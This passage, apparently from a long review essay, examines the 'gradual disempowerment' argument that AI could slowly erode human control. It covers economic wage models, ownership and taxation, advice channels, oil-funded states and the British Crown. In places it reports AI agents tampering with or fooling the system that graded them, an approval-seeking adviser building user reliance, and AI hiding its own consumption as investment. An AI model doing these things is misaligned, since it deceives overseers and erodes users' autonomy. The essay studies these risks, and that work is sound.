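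In Sahoo's simulation, this decline becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Formal ways to challenge AI decisions, along with guaranteed attention for high-impact problems, delay that point to between 25 and 35 years. These figures come from simulated equations, not records of real governments, so they are weak evidence of when this would happen. The simulation more believably illustrates that a right to challenge a decision does little good unless someone knows enough to use it.

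### Ideas that no longer need people

Ideas have always needed people to create, spread and adopt them, and this has limited how harmful an idea can become. The Shakers, a Christian sect that forbade sex, had several thousand members in nineteenth-century America but have almost died out, because they could only grow by converting or adopting people. An idea that ruined everyone who believed it would run out of believers even faster. But the limit is loose, since some ideologies have sent millions of people to their deaths and still spread because enough believers survived.

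AI can write an article instead of a person, decide who sees it, and repeat its contents in later answers. Other AI systems can then read the article and act on it. Suppose automated purchasing systems pick up the idea from one another's reports that suppliers with human staff are unreliable. The idea could spread without any person believing it. People at those suppliers would lose orders, but their losses wouldn't stop the idea from spreading, because they were never the ones passing it on.

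In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes on the paper, Tom Davidson says he thinks this is a great point. He writes that until now, culture has only evolved in directions that kept people productive, and therefore alive. Duvenaud imagines where culture might go without that constraint. In his example, a small community lives happily on an acre of land, and the surrounding society comes to see this as "criminally decadent" because the same land and energy could run millions of virtual beings it finds more deserving.

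A critic in the online discussion doubted that culture could keep people from seeing their own situation. He asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods. This is a good objection to the idea that AI-made culture could hide a famine. It is weaker against the idea that such culture could slowly change what people admire or think they deserve, because a politician who shared the new values would not see a problem.

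### How a remedy can shift the burden

Each of these mechanisms might be manageable on its own. A healthy state could tax the AI economy and support people who had lost their wages, and an active public culture could hold the state accountable. Kulveit and colleagues worry that people will try to repair each system by relying on another that is also weakening.

Redistribution is the main example. Suppose AI eliminates most jobs and the government pays everyone a basic income from taxes on AI companies. This replaces the lost wages, but it makes people dependent on the government just when the government needs them less. Someone who lives on a state income can't easily move to another state the way a worker can leave a bad employer for a better one. The companies whose taxes fund the income also have a strong reason to lobby the government.

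Handing work to AI could also turn people against one another. When people earn their own living, Duvenaud told Wiblin, a neighbour's success doesn't usually harm them. If everyone lives on a fixed amount of public money, each group gains by arguing that another deserves less, and the government has to decide whose way of life to pay for. He concedes that people could also band together and demand more for everyone.

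Redistribution may still be the right policy, since the alternative could be poverty. But it makes people's livelihoods depend on keeping one institution aligned with their interests, instead of on thousands of employers who each need workers.

Mutual reinforcement can work for people as well as against them. In Lo and Zhao's model, a larger human population can offer AI more repairs, which makes helping people more worthwhile for AI, and that help lets the population grow. When the population shrinks, the same loop runs in reverse. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another, so a change in either direction may speed up, but we can't infer the direction from that alone.

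### A firm, a ministry and a reader

The owner of a furniture workshop hands her accounts and customer emails to an AI system, which costs less than her bookkeeper and answers at midnight. Two years later she lets it choose the designs and order the timber. Sales go up, and she stops taking apprentices because there is nothing left for them to practise on. Then she lets it negotiate and sign contracts, because her customers' AI systems order from whoever replies first. By then most of those customers are automated warehouses, so the workshop makes shelving instead of the kitchen tables it used to make.

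The bookkeeper applies for unemployment benefit from a ministry that has just started using AI to sort claims. Her claim takes three days instead of nine weeks. Next, the ministry lets the system decide routine claims and keeps its caseworkers for appeals. The system makes fewer mistakes than the caseworkers did, so the ministry doesn't replace them when they retire. Then the system starts drafting the benefit rules, and the minister chooses among three drafts. She is glad to have them because each includes a cost forecast that her remaining staff couldn't produce. Most of the ministry's money now comes from taxes on AI companies, and any draft those companies would dislike includes a forecast of lost revenue.

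While filling in forms, the bookkeeper asks an AI assistant to summarise the news about benefits. The summaries are good, so she lets it choose what news she reads each morning. When the ministry asks the public about its new rules, she has the assistant write her reply, because it writes better arguments than she does. The ministry's system condenses her reply and 200,000 others, most of them also written by AI, into a page for the minister.

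None of the three chose foolishly. If the owner had insisted on negotiating herself, she would have lost the contracts. If the minister had kept human caseworkers for everything, people would have waited nine weeks for money they needed. A reply the bookkeeper wrote herself would probably have been less persuasive. Many people would have had to act together to get a different result, for instance through a law that reserved certain decisions for people in every workshop and ministry.

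### Competition against correction

People do pass such laws, and this is the argument's weakest point. The argument depends on competition moving decisions to AI faster than people deliberately take them back, and Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate either speed.

A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Let h be the share of important decisions that people still make. Each year, competition moves a fraction s of those decisions to AI, and people take back a fraction c of the decisions AI makes. The share eventually settles at

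h = c ÷ (s + c)

Suppose that each year people hand AI 6% of the decisions they still make and take back 2% of the decisions AI makes. People eventually make 25% of all decisions. If they instead hand over 2% and take back 6%, they eventually make 75%. As long as people take back some decisions each year, their share never falls to zero.

But if people's power to take decisions back shrinks along with their influence, they recover only c × h of AI's decisions each year. Then h settles at 1 − s ÷ c if c is bigger than s, and falls to zero otherwise. With s at 6% and c at 2%, people now lose all their influence, while with s at 2% and c at 6% they keep about 67%. So the argument needs evidence both that competition is strong and that people become less able to correct course as they lose influence. Claims 3 and 5 are meant to support the second point.

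Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes things worse, leaving out the ways people fight back and treating society as passive. He cites strikes in the creative industries over the use of AI. He expects more resistance than the machine-breakers put up in the nineteenth century, because many of the threatened workers are highly skilled and may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, and suggests that the European Union's labour laws may soften job losses while the United States moves faster. A global and permanent loss of control would have to happen in every country despite these differences.

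Jedlička is right that people will resist, but some of his examples depend on leverage that people might lose. Screenwriters can win limits on AI by striking only while studios need them to write scripts. So resistance is a good reason to expect correction early on, but a weaker one later, unless people use the early years to win protections that don't depend on their labour.

His point about countries is harder to answer. A firm that falls well behind its rivals for ten years may close, but a country that does so only ends up somewhat poorer. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that falling behind militarily is more dangerous, but their argument then depends on how likely countries are to attack or coerce slower neighbours, which has little to do with workshops and wages.

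In the online discussion, one critic said much of his disagreement with the argument's defenders was about whether keeping people in charge is a one-time cost or a continuing one. Suppose two equally rich groups compete, and only one keeps its people in control. If that group loses 10% of its wealth once and then grows as fast as the other, it permanently keeps 47% of their combined wealth. If it instead grows by 3% a year while the other grows by 5%, its share falls to 28% after fifty years and 13% after a hundred. A member of the Kulveit team replied that the outcome depends on how difficult it is to coordinate. If coordination is easy, people may be fine, but if it is hard, they may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open".

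Correction can also go wrong. In the model by Lo and Zhao, people can restrict AI systems that they judge, imperfectly, to be self-interested. Penalties that are too weak change nothing, while overly strong ones favour systems that only look helpful or find a way around the checks. Lo and Zhao point to a 2026 test at OpenAI with about 1,200 AI agents, in which much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Judging AI systems also takes effort but benefits everyone, so each person is tempted to leave it to somebody else.

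This explains what the two speeds depend on, but not how fast either one is. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. But he told Wiblin he thinks the most likely future is one where gradual disempowerment gets only part of the way before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. His figure therefore can't be used as an estimate of how strong competition is.

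Another critic asked only for a simple story in which every step is plausible and power ends up with AI, not with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians. The furniture workshop example doesn't meet this request, because the owner still collects the profits even if she understands little about how the workshop earns them.

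## Whether owning AI systems would keep people in control

The owner of the furniture workshop no longer chooses the designs or signs the contracts, but she still owns the business. She could sell it, close it, or tell her AI system to start making kitchen tables again. If every AI system had an owner like her, people as a group would still control the economy, no matter how little of the work they did.

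In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson develops this into the strongest theoretical objection to the argument. He expects wages to disappear, but he thinks all of humanity could lose power only if AI is misaligned. If AI does what its owners want, he expects a small number of people to end up with power, which could be terrible for everyone else but would still leave some humans in control.

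Davidson can imagine coherent stories in which researchers solve alignment and everyone loses power anyway, but he guesses that they are about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the chance of those alternatives were 20%, the chance of total disempowerment with aligned AI would be about 2%. He spent only a couple of days on his notes and doesn't derive the estimate from anything, so it mainly reflects how convincing he found the stories.

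### Where the money would go

Davidson argues that if AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, developers can keep making copies until those wages barely cover the cost of the computers, which leaves the AI systems with nothing to save. If AI systems still earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

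He doesn't see why competition would change this. An owner who spends time checking her AI's decisions may lose to one who doesn't, but she can stop checking and still keep her shares, since nothing forces her to give them to the AI.

In a reply under the notes, David Duvenaud doubted that AI would be unable to save. He pointed out that companies also compete, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and build a lasting advantage. Davidson granted that AI wages wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but he expected them to come close. Duvenaud also thought AI income would be as hard to tax as corporate income, because an AI system could pass off its own consumption as a business expense. For example, a system that likes having more computers could buy ten thousand of them and record them as an investment. Davidson found this interesting and noted that it would be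 a problem even if AI earned no wages.

None of this helps people who own nothing. Davidson acknowledges that only a small fraction of people would have significant income from capital. The essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI which replaces labour would entrench whoever already has power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do every task people can.) The bookkeeper who lost her job at the workshop owns no shares, so it makes little difference to her whether a few hundred strangers control the economy or nobody does.

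### What economic models say about wages

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model what happens to wages when machines can do everything. They divide all work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing they require. Machines can do every task below a rising threshold, and people do the rest. Automation pushes wages down by crowding workers into fewer tasks, but it also leads to more investment in machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. Wages depend on which effect is stronger.

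| Scenario | What machines can do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | About 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without ever reaching the end | They keep rising, roughly in step with output |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
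| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then slow progress | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

After the collapse, a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages fall from about 1.4 units of output to 0.5, while the economy in the baseline AGI scenario settles into growth of 18% a year. A family with a large share portfolio would barely notice the lost wages, but a family without one would lose almost two-thirds of its income.

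In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) seems more optimistic about wages. He assumes that AI can do any work given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. AI eventually does all the work that is essential for growth, such as producing energy, though people may work alongside it. Other work, perhaps hospitality or live performance, may stay with people because it isn't worth the computing power needed to do it. A worker's wage then depends on how much computing power their work saves.

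In the simplest case, where all work is essential, labour's share of income is

labour's share = H ÷ (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power and H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers. Suppose H is 100. When Q is also 100, workers receive half of all income. When Q reaches 9,900, they receive 1%, even though their pay hasn't fallen. Restrepo shows that labour's share tends to zero while total wages stay at least as high as before AGI. His reasoning is that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to, so a competitive market has to pay them at least that much.

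This is compatible with the wage collapse because the two models start from different places. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, while Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 60% of tasks. That makes the remaining human work scarce and well paid, an advantage that full automation removes. In their model too, workers end up no worse off than if machines had never done anything, but the fall in wages would still hurt people whose mortgage payments depend on their current salaries.

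Restrepo's guarantee also applies only to workers as a group, so some of them can lose while others gain. And it assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If land or energy is scarce too, people in the zone without AI have to compete for it with the rest of the economy, and the proof fails. Restrepo still expects the total of wages and land income to rise. But that is reassuring only for people who own land, and Duvenaud worries about people whom automated businesses outbid for it. When Korinek and Suh add a scarce resource such as minerals, wages eventually fall to what machines earn, even if there are always some tasks that machines can't do.

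Others dispute that AI will do everything essential. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task still can't be automated, workers can keep a fixed share of income however much computing power there is. The exact result depends on a particular formula for how physical and mental work combine. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people will still have to check AI's work, because unchecked AI would produce things that look useful but aren't. If so, people would keep some bargaining power as well as some income. But AI may learn to do the checking, and people may get worse at it as they practice less.

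### What the models leave out

These models are about income and include very little about control. In Korinek and Suh's model, a single household represents everyone and owns all the machines, so AI can't take ownership away from people. They write that in the simplest version, the household "makes no interesting economic decisions". Restrepo says most income would go to the owners of computing power, but leaves open who they would be. He suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns.

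In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit objects to this way of modelling the future. Economists usually assume that a state enforces property rights, people have fairly stable preferences, and all consumers are people. Each assumption might fail once AI is far more capable than people. If an AI system owned capital and spent it on its own goals, for example, the economy could grow quickly without producing much that people want.

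To illustrate the danger, he calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. This somewhat overstates his case, because the assumptions aren't independent (a state that enforces property rights also makes it harder for AI to acquire property) and a model can be useful even when one assumption is slightly wrong. But he is right that we can't use a model that assumes secure ownership to predict whether ownership will be secure.

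Korinek and Suh touch on control when they consider jobs that society might reserve for people, such as judges, priests and lawmakers. They find that slowing automation can keep wages growing forever. This reduces output only slightly at first, but eventually the economy loses almost all the output it could have had. A country with no rivals might willingly accept that loss, but if its neighbours automated fully, its economy would become tiny compared with theirs.

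### Getting richer with a shrinking share

People whose income is growing may not notice for a long time that they are losing influence. Suppose people own everything today and the population stays the same. Suppose also that total wealth grows by 20% a year, a little faster than the economy in the baseline AGI scenario, but people's wealth grows by only 17%. After t years, their share of the total is (1.17 ÷ 1.20)ᵗ.

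| Year | Human-held wealth compared with today | Human share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × | 100% |
| 10 | 4.8 × | 78% |
| 25 | 51 × | 53% |
| 50 | about 2,600 × | 28% |
| 100 | about 6.6 million × | 8% |

After 25 years people are about 50 times richer, and their share has fallen to about 53%. Three years later they no longer own the majority. People have become richer every year up to then, so a politician who warned about the falling share would struggle to get elected.

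Davidson would ask who owns the other 47%. If people own every AI system and every company, the wealth can't go to anyone else. The example works only if AI systems can own property, some companies have no human shareholders, or the AI systems that manage people's money keep some of it. So the example doesn't show that people would lose their share, only that a small yearly loss would be enough to cause this and would hurt them little.

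The tax he suggests would help a lot here. Suppose the government taxes the 20% return on wealth that people don't own at a rate of 50%, and gives the money to people. Their share of wealth then settles at about 77%. A 10% tax would hold it at about 40%. But if people's ability to collect the tax shrinks in proportion to their share of wealth, the 50% tax holds their share at 70%, and the 10% tax can't stop it from falling towards zero. So a modest tax might be enough or useless, depending on whether people can still enforce it when they own less.

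### Who would enforce the owners' rights

Most property today amounts to an entry in a database belonging to a company or a state. Kulveit replied to Davidson that people who live on investments, or on taxes from AI, depend on the state to protect those entries, so they have more to lose if the state stops serving them. Davidson asked why this would be worse than now, since property already depends completely on the state. Duvenaud answered that someone who loses her savings but can still work won't starve, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension might.

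Without wages, nearly everyone would be in the pensioner's position. Davidson accepted this for people who would live on taxes, but pointed out that many others would own capital. As a remedy, his notes suggest that the state could give everyone a sum of money from AI taxes, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income then wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year. This would protect people if the government lost interest in them, but the government could still decide to take the accounts.

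Duvenaud also raised the problem that many people can't invest in the companies that matter. When he wrote, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to buy shares in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, even with good advice.

Another participant replied that these rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they give AI no advantage. Duvenaud thought the few AI systems inside a successful company could copy themselves and build on their position very quickly. Davidson concluded that the rules would mostly favour the people who are allowed to invest. Davidson's argument is stronger, because unequal access explains why some people would fall behind others, but not why people as a whole would fall behind AI.

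### Whose instructions an institution's AI would follow

Davidson finds it hard to see how the people at the top could lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and he thinks dozens of people control them. He doubts that a president or chief executive would let an AI system take over if it did what they wanted.

Kulveit thinks the person nominally in charge of an institution often serves it more than it serves them. A chief executive who refuses to cut costs, for example, may soon be replaced. So Kulveit expects an institution's AI to serve the institution's interests, and the institution's leaders may keep their titles but lose their power, much as British monarchs did.

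He describes two possibilities for a government's AI. If it serves the state in general, officials end up approving whatever it proposes, and no person has much real power. If it serves the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, which citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson replied that officials would foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also asked why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's official purpose of protecting its people.

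A country that fears a coup will want a government AI that no single official can redirect. But making the AI harder for officials to redirect also makes it harder for them to correct when it goes wrong. Letting parliament change the AI's instructions by vote would guard against both dangers, provided that members understood what they were voting on.

### Whether owners would keep wanting the same things

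Davidson thinks that if people had most of the money, they would also keep control of culture. AI might write nearly all the books and films, but people would choose which ones to pay for. Some people would fall for AI products that exploited their weaknesses, as some already do with TikTok. But they would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing.

Kulveit thinks this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. In his essay, he compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. The parents can usually change what she wants, often just by explaining the consequences or showing her something new. Even if she had a large trust fund, she would still mostly want what the adults around her had taught her to want.

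Davidson argued that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would still control what shapes their wants. Duvenaud replied that people already own the companies that produce clickbait. Shareholders want profits, so the companies compete for attention, whatever the shareholders would like to read. This reply is strong because it holds even if AI systems do what they are told.

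Resisting may not take much money, though. Another participant imagined that groups on humanity's side paid for only 1% of AI-made content. If that was enough to make their content about as engaging as the other 99%, people could choose whichever they found more appealing. This would work as long as people could find the 1% and hadn't already come to prefer the rest.

### Whether honest advice would be enough

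Davidson's objection relies heavily on truthful AI. If leaders were about to lose power, their AI assistants would tell them. Because there are so few leaders, they could then agree to stop. They would also deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke the agreement.

David Krueger, another of the paper's authors, thinks leaders might understand the danger and go ahead anyway. Someone might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting an AI do as it pleases afterwards. Once some people took such deals, others would have to follow or lose their positions. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and no division is obviously correct.

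Davidson replied that this story still involves misaligned AI, since the leader could otherwise hand over to an AI that represented his interests. Krueger disagreed. He mainly worries that safer AI will perform worse, so people may know how to align AI and still not do it. In the discussion of the original paper, a defender of the argument imagined an obedient AI offering to build a successor that would beat the competition but had only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who was about to lose everything might well agree. If owners accepted ten such offers, and the risks were independent, the chance that every successor was aligned would be about 35%.

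Davidson also tried to make the strongest case against his own view. In one scenario, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people use AI systems that don't seek power but spend most resources on worthless goals of their own. The countries can't agree to stop because neither side can verify the other's AI. Verification would require one country's AI to inspect the other's code and training data, and the other country fears that the inspecting AI would pass on what it learned. People adopt beliefs that justify the situation, and they prefer AI that doesn't challenge those beliefs.

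In another story, researchers have solved alignment, but companies don't sell truthful AI because it makes them and their customers look bad. Eventually even the companies' own staff don't have it. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but still doubted that it was a large risk, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. When Duvenaud pointed out that leaders often choose bad advisers today, Davidson conceded that AI advisers might fail to warn people clearly about relative disempowerment, but thought they were less likely to miss a threat to everyone's lives.

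### How an adviser can build reliance

Even an adviser that never lies may have a reason to make people depend on it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI that can only give advice. In each round, a person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The share of decisions in which they follow it, written ε, changes as follows:

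next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The adviser's reward is the person's approval, and people who already rely on the adviser give the same answer more approval. So the adviser can give the most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance and earns more approval later.

In Oberman's example, reliance doesn't fade. If the person starts with no reliance, building it loses the adviser 0.1 units of approval now and gains it 0.01 units in every later round. The adviser values each round 5% less than the one before. The later gains add up to about 0.097 units in a conversation of 15 rounds and about 0.102 in one of 16, so building reliance benefits the adviser only if the conversation lasts at least 16 rounds. If the relationship never ends, the formulas imply that the adviser keeps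 building reliance until the person follows about 47% of its advice, or about 90% if the adviser values each round only 1% less than the one before.

Oberman doesn't model whether the advice is true, so both kinds of message could be honest. Checking messages one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because an adviser can build reliance by recommending what the person was going to do anyway. An externally set limit on the adviser's influence restricts how much control the person can lose. Wiping the adviser's memory often enough removes its reason to build reliance, but neither measure undoes the effects of past advice.

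This is only a limited objection to Davidson's argument. The adviser in the model seeks approval, while Davidson has in mind one that serves its user's interests, which might warn people that they were relying on it too much. The model also leaves out people who use advice to make a better plan of their own, and it covers only one person and one adviser, so it doesn't show whether a whole society would lose control. But it does show that truthfulness isn't enough by itself, and that what the adviser gains when people return also matters.

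### Whether AI could stay half-aligned

Gradual disempowerment differs most from other AI risks when AI is somewhat misaligned but isn't trying to seize power. Davidson doubts that this situation could last, because people would have millions of AI systems, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person, work on alignment for years. If the systems were aligned enough to make progress, they would help build better-aligned successors, which would make further progress. If they were sabotaging the work, the danger would be the familiar one of AI that seeks power.

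Davidson sees one way for the middle condition to persist. AI systems might pursue good results on whatever people can measure, whether or not they had solved the actual problem. They wouldn't hide this, so he thinks people would probably notice. People would still have to fix it, though, and he admits that alignment might get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and its work more complicated. Companies might also put most of their AI researchers to work on making AI more capable, since that is what they can sell. His argument gives a good reason to expect fast progress on alignment, but it doesn't guarantee that progress would be fast enough.

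### When handing over decisions would be good

Davidson also questions whether people should want to keep making the decisions. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and compares leaving them in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. A well-aligned AI might get people much more of what they want, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake.

Oberman defines a person's power as what they can secure no matter what the adviser says, so relying on even an excellent adviser reduces it. But when he measures overall loss, he also credits the adviser with the good it does. A patient who follows a brilliant doctor's every instruction may be healthier but less able to manage without her. Whether the patient should accept this depends on how sure he is about the doctor and whether he could find another one.

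Davidson's case is therefore strongest when people can still replace the AI and have good evidence that it is aligned. Krueger doubts that they will wait for such evidence, because an owner who decides that the AI seems fine and hands over control at once will get ahead of one who takes the time to gather it. Davidson himself says he would want strong evidence of deep alignment before allowing companies without human owners.

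### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement is about the word "aligned". Kulveit uses it for AI that does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants reasonably well. He thinks people could lose power even if all AI were aligned in this sense. He agrees that gradual disempowerment would need misaligned AI if "aligned" meant doing what humanity would want after careful reflection. Agreeing on a definition wouldn't end the dispute, because Davidson replied that even with AI aligned in Kulveit's weaker sense, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

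They also disagree about how much owners would lose by staying in control. The workshop owner has real power if she can tell her AI to make kitchen tables again and lose 1% of her profits, but if doing so would put her out of business within a month, her ownership only gives her an income for as long as she doesn't interfere. Neither Davidson nor Krueger has measured this loss. Davidson expects it to be small for the people at the top, because aligned AI can compete on their behalf and help them reach agreements. Krueger expects it to be large, because he thinks the safest AI will rarely be the most competitive.

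## Historical cases of slowly lost power

No society has yet handed most of its work to AI, so the nearest evidence comes from cases in which power shifted slowly for other reasons. Governments funded by oil show what can happen when a state needs its citizens less. The history of the British Crown helps show whether someone can keep a title but lose the power that came with it. The many cases of elected leaders dismantling democracies by legal steps give some idea of how often people reverse a gradual loss of power.

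### Governments that live on oil

A rentier state is a country whose government gets much of its income from abroad, for something that few of its people work to produce. Oil is the usual example. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya have each at times drawn more than half of their government revenue from it. According to the rentier thesis, a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes is less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits.

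For two decades the evidence came mostly from studies of single countries in the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, so there was little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the thesis on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and estimated how the score depended on the country's situation five years earlier:

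score = 0.25 × score five years earlier − 0.035 × fuel exports as a percentage of GDP + other factors

The other factors include average income, religion and membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Fuel exports came to about 45% of Nigeria's GDP, so on this estimate oil lowered its score by a little over 1.5 points. Oil lowered scores more in poor countries. In a country of 20 million people, a new field that exported $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if average income started at $800, but by 0.16 if it started at $8,000. Both figures allow for the extra income, which by itself favours democracy.

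Ross then tested explanations for the link between oil and weaker democracy. If oil weakens democracy because it replaces taxes, its apparent effect should shrink once the calculation includes revenue from personal and company taxes. It shrank by 17%. Adding government spending, which can buy support, reduced the effect by 7%, and adding military budgets reduced it by 6%. Ross calls these tests crude, but they leave most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an effect. His data are therefore stronger evidence that oil and democracy conflict than they are for the usual explanation of why.

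He also found that countries that exported food or other farm goods didn't become less democratic, a side result that bears more directly on AI. Farming employs many more people than oil production, and less of the money it earns goes straight to the government. We would expect this result if people keep their influence by being needed, though the comparison can't separate the effect of the jobs from the effect of the money.

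### Whether oil was to blame

Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences may explain both its politics and its dependence on oil. One way around this problem is to compare each country only with itself at other times. When Ross did this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he noted in a footnote.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo based their study *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) on this objection. They collected data going back to 1800 to see whether countries became less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Of 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they judged that only eight might have suffered politically as a result.

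*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) uses the same data and model but lets the effect of oil change around 1980. It too finds no strong sign of a curse before the 1970s. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with at least $100 worth of oil per person a year became democracies at almost the same rate as other dictatorships. After 1980, the others did so at more than twice the rate of that group, and at five times the rate of those with at least $500 per person. The older data had hidden this change because no country produced $100 worth of oil per person until 1918, so more than half of the two centuries Haber and Menaldo studied had no significant oil producers.

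Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil profits. A handful of foreign companies kept most of them until the 1970s, when governments nationalised their oil industries or forced the companies to accept better contracts. Andersen and Ross also object to Haber and Menaldo's count of 53 countries. Most of those countries did become more democratic, but countries without much oil democratised further and faster, a comparison Haber and Menaldo hadn't made.

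Researchers still dispute whether oil harms democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) traces the apparent worldwide pattern to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa. Ross's own figures give this some support, since the effect of oil shrinks by about 60%, but doesn't vanish, once he treats the Arabian Peninsula as a special case. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) pooled the existing studies and found a negative, nontrivial link between oil and democracy that varies considerably by region. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) finds no consensus that a political curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil keeps authoritarian governments in power. *Ballots over Barrels*, by the same pair, studies Guyana, a new oil producer that looks like an ideal case for the thesis, and concludes that its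 political problems don't come from oil.

Some of the best evidence that oil money matters comes from countries where it declined. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) covers 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Many countries without oil also became more democratic in this period, but these producers exceeded the general trend by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after 15 years, and by about 13 points if they peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell, protests for democracy grew, elections became more competitive, and governments didn't respond with more violence. But these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. Ross also co-wrote this study, so the three papers that provide the main evidence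 for the thesis here are less independent than they might appear.

### Oil money and AI money

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply the resource curse to AI. They argue that powerful people invest in everyone else because it pays. A state builds schools because educated workers bring in more revenue, and a company offers free laundry because a good employee might otherwise leave for a competitor. A rentier state has less reason to invest in ordinary people because its revenue doesn't depend on them. Drago and Laine fear that AI able to do all work would weaken this incentive for every government and employer.

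Their list of rentier states includes Norway, alongside Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. Norway has stayed a democracy, and Ross saw no clear political damage from oil there, in Britain or in the United States. This is a serious gap in the comparison, because most of the evidence concerns dictatorships lasting longer than they otherwise would, whereas gradual disempowerment would have to weaken working democracies.

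Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were strong before it found oil, which would be encouraging for other democracies. But its fuel exports were only about 13% of GDP in 1995, and its government still needed Norwegians to work and pay taxes. AI could remove that need, and the history of oil states doesn't show whether strong institutions alone would then be enough to protect democracy.

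Oil began to hold back democracy only after nationalisation, when governments rather than foreign companies received most of the profits. If AI profits stay with companies that governments struggle to tax, governments will still need money from ordinary people for as long as those people have incomes to tax. That might protect people's influence over the state for a while, though the companies would also have a great deal of influence.

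One online critic of the comparison argued that AI can't make anyone a rentier. Oil is already in the ground and its owner knows roughly what it is worth, but the owner of an AI system has to keep spending to stay ahead of stronger or cheaper rivals. The difference is real, but it helps ordinary people only if they are useful in that competition.

Oil states also illustrate relative disempowerment. Ross describes governments that keep taxes low and spend freely so that fewer people demand a say. A basic income paid from AI taxes could have the same effect, even if the government did not intend it. But oil runs out, and 33 of the 36 countries became more democratic as their production fell. There is no obvious reason to expect AI production to peak in the same way.

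### How the British Crown lost its power

In his reply to Davidson, Kulveit used Britain as an example of how leaders can keep their titles but lose their power. The British state still does a great deal in the king's name. Its tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from a chain of bodies that collected customs from around the thirteenth century. At that time the king had a large say in the duties and could spend the proceeds, but he has since lost both powers. Similarly, the owner of the furniture workshop might have her name on every contract but no say in any of them.

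A critic in the same exchange answered that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I tried to rule against Parliament, lost a civil war, and was executed in 1649. His son regained the throne but had to accept more limits. When James II defied Parliament again, his opponents drove him out and gave the crown to a king who would give up more power. French revolutionaries later executed Louis XVI. The critic also counted the American Revolution, though Parliament had imposed the taxes the colonists resented. On the critic's account, British monarchs surrendered the rest of their power peacefully only after all this, because they had seen what happened to kings who didn't. The equivalent for AI would be systems that took some countries by force, after which other countries gave in without a fight, which is much closer to the usual story of a sudden takeover.

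The critic is right that it was obvious to people in England in 1649 that power was changing hands. The most dramatic change, the abolition of the monarchy that year, lasted only eleven years, but the limits that Parliament imposed in 1689 endured. Much of what followed was undramatic. No monarch has refused to approve an act of Parliament since 1708, although the formal power to refuse remains, and historians can't name a day on which the Crown became ceremonial. The example therefore supports Kulveit's claim that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not the further claim that power can be lost without anyone fighting over it.

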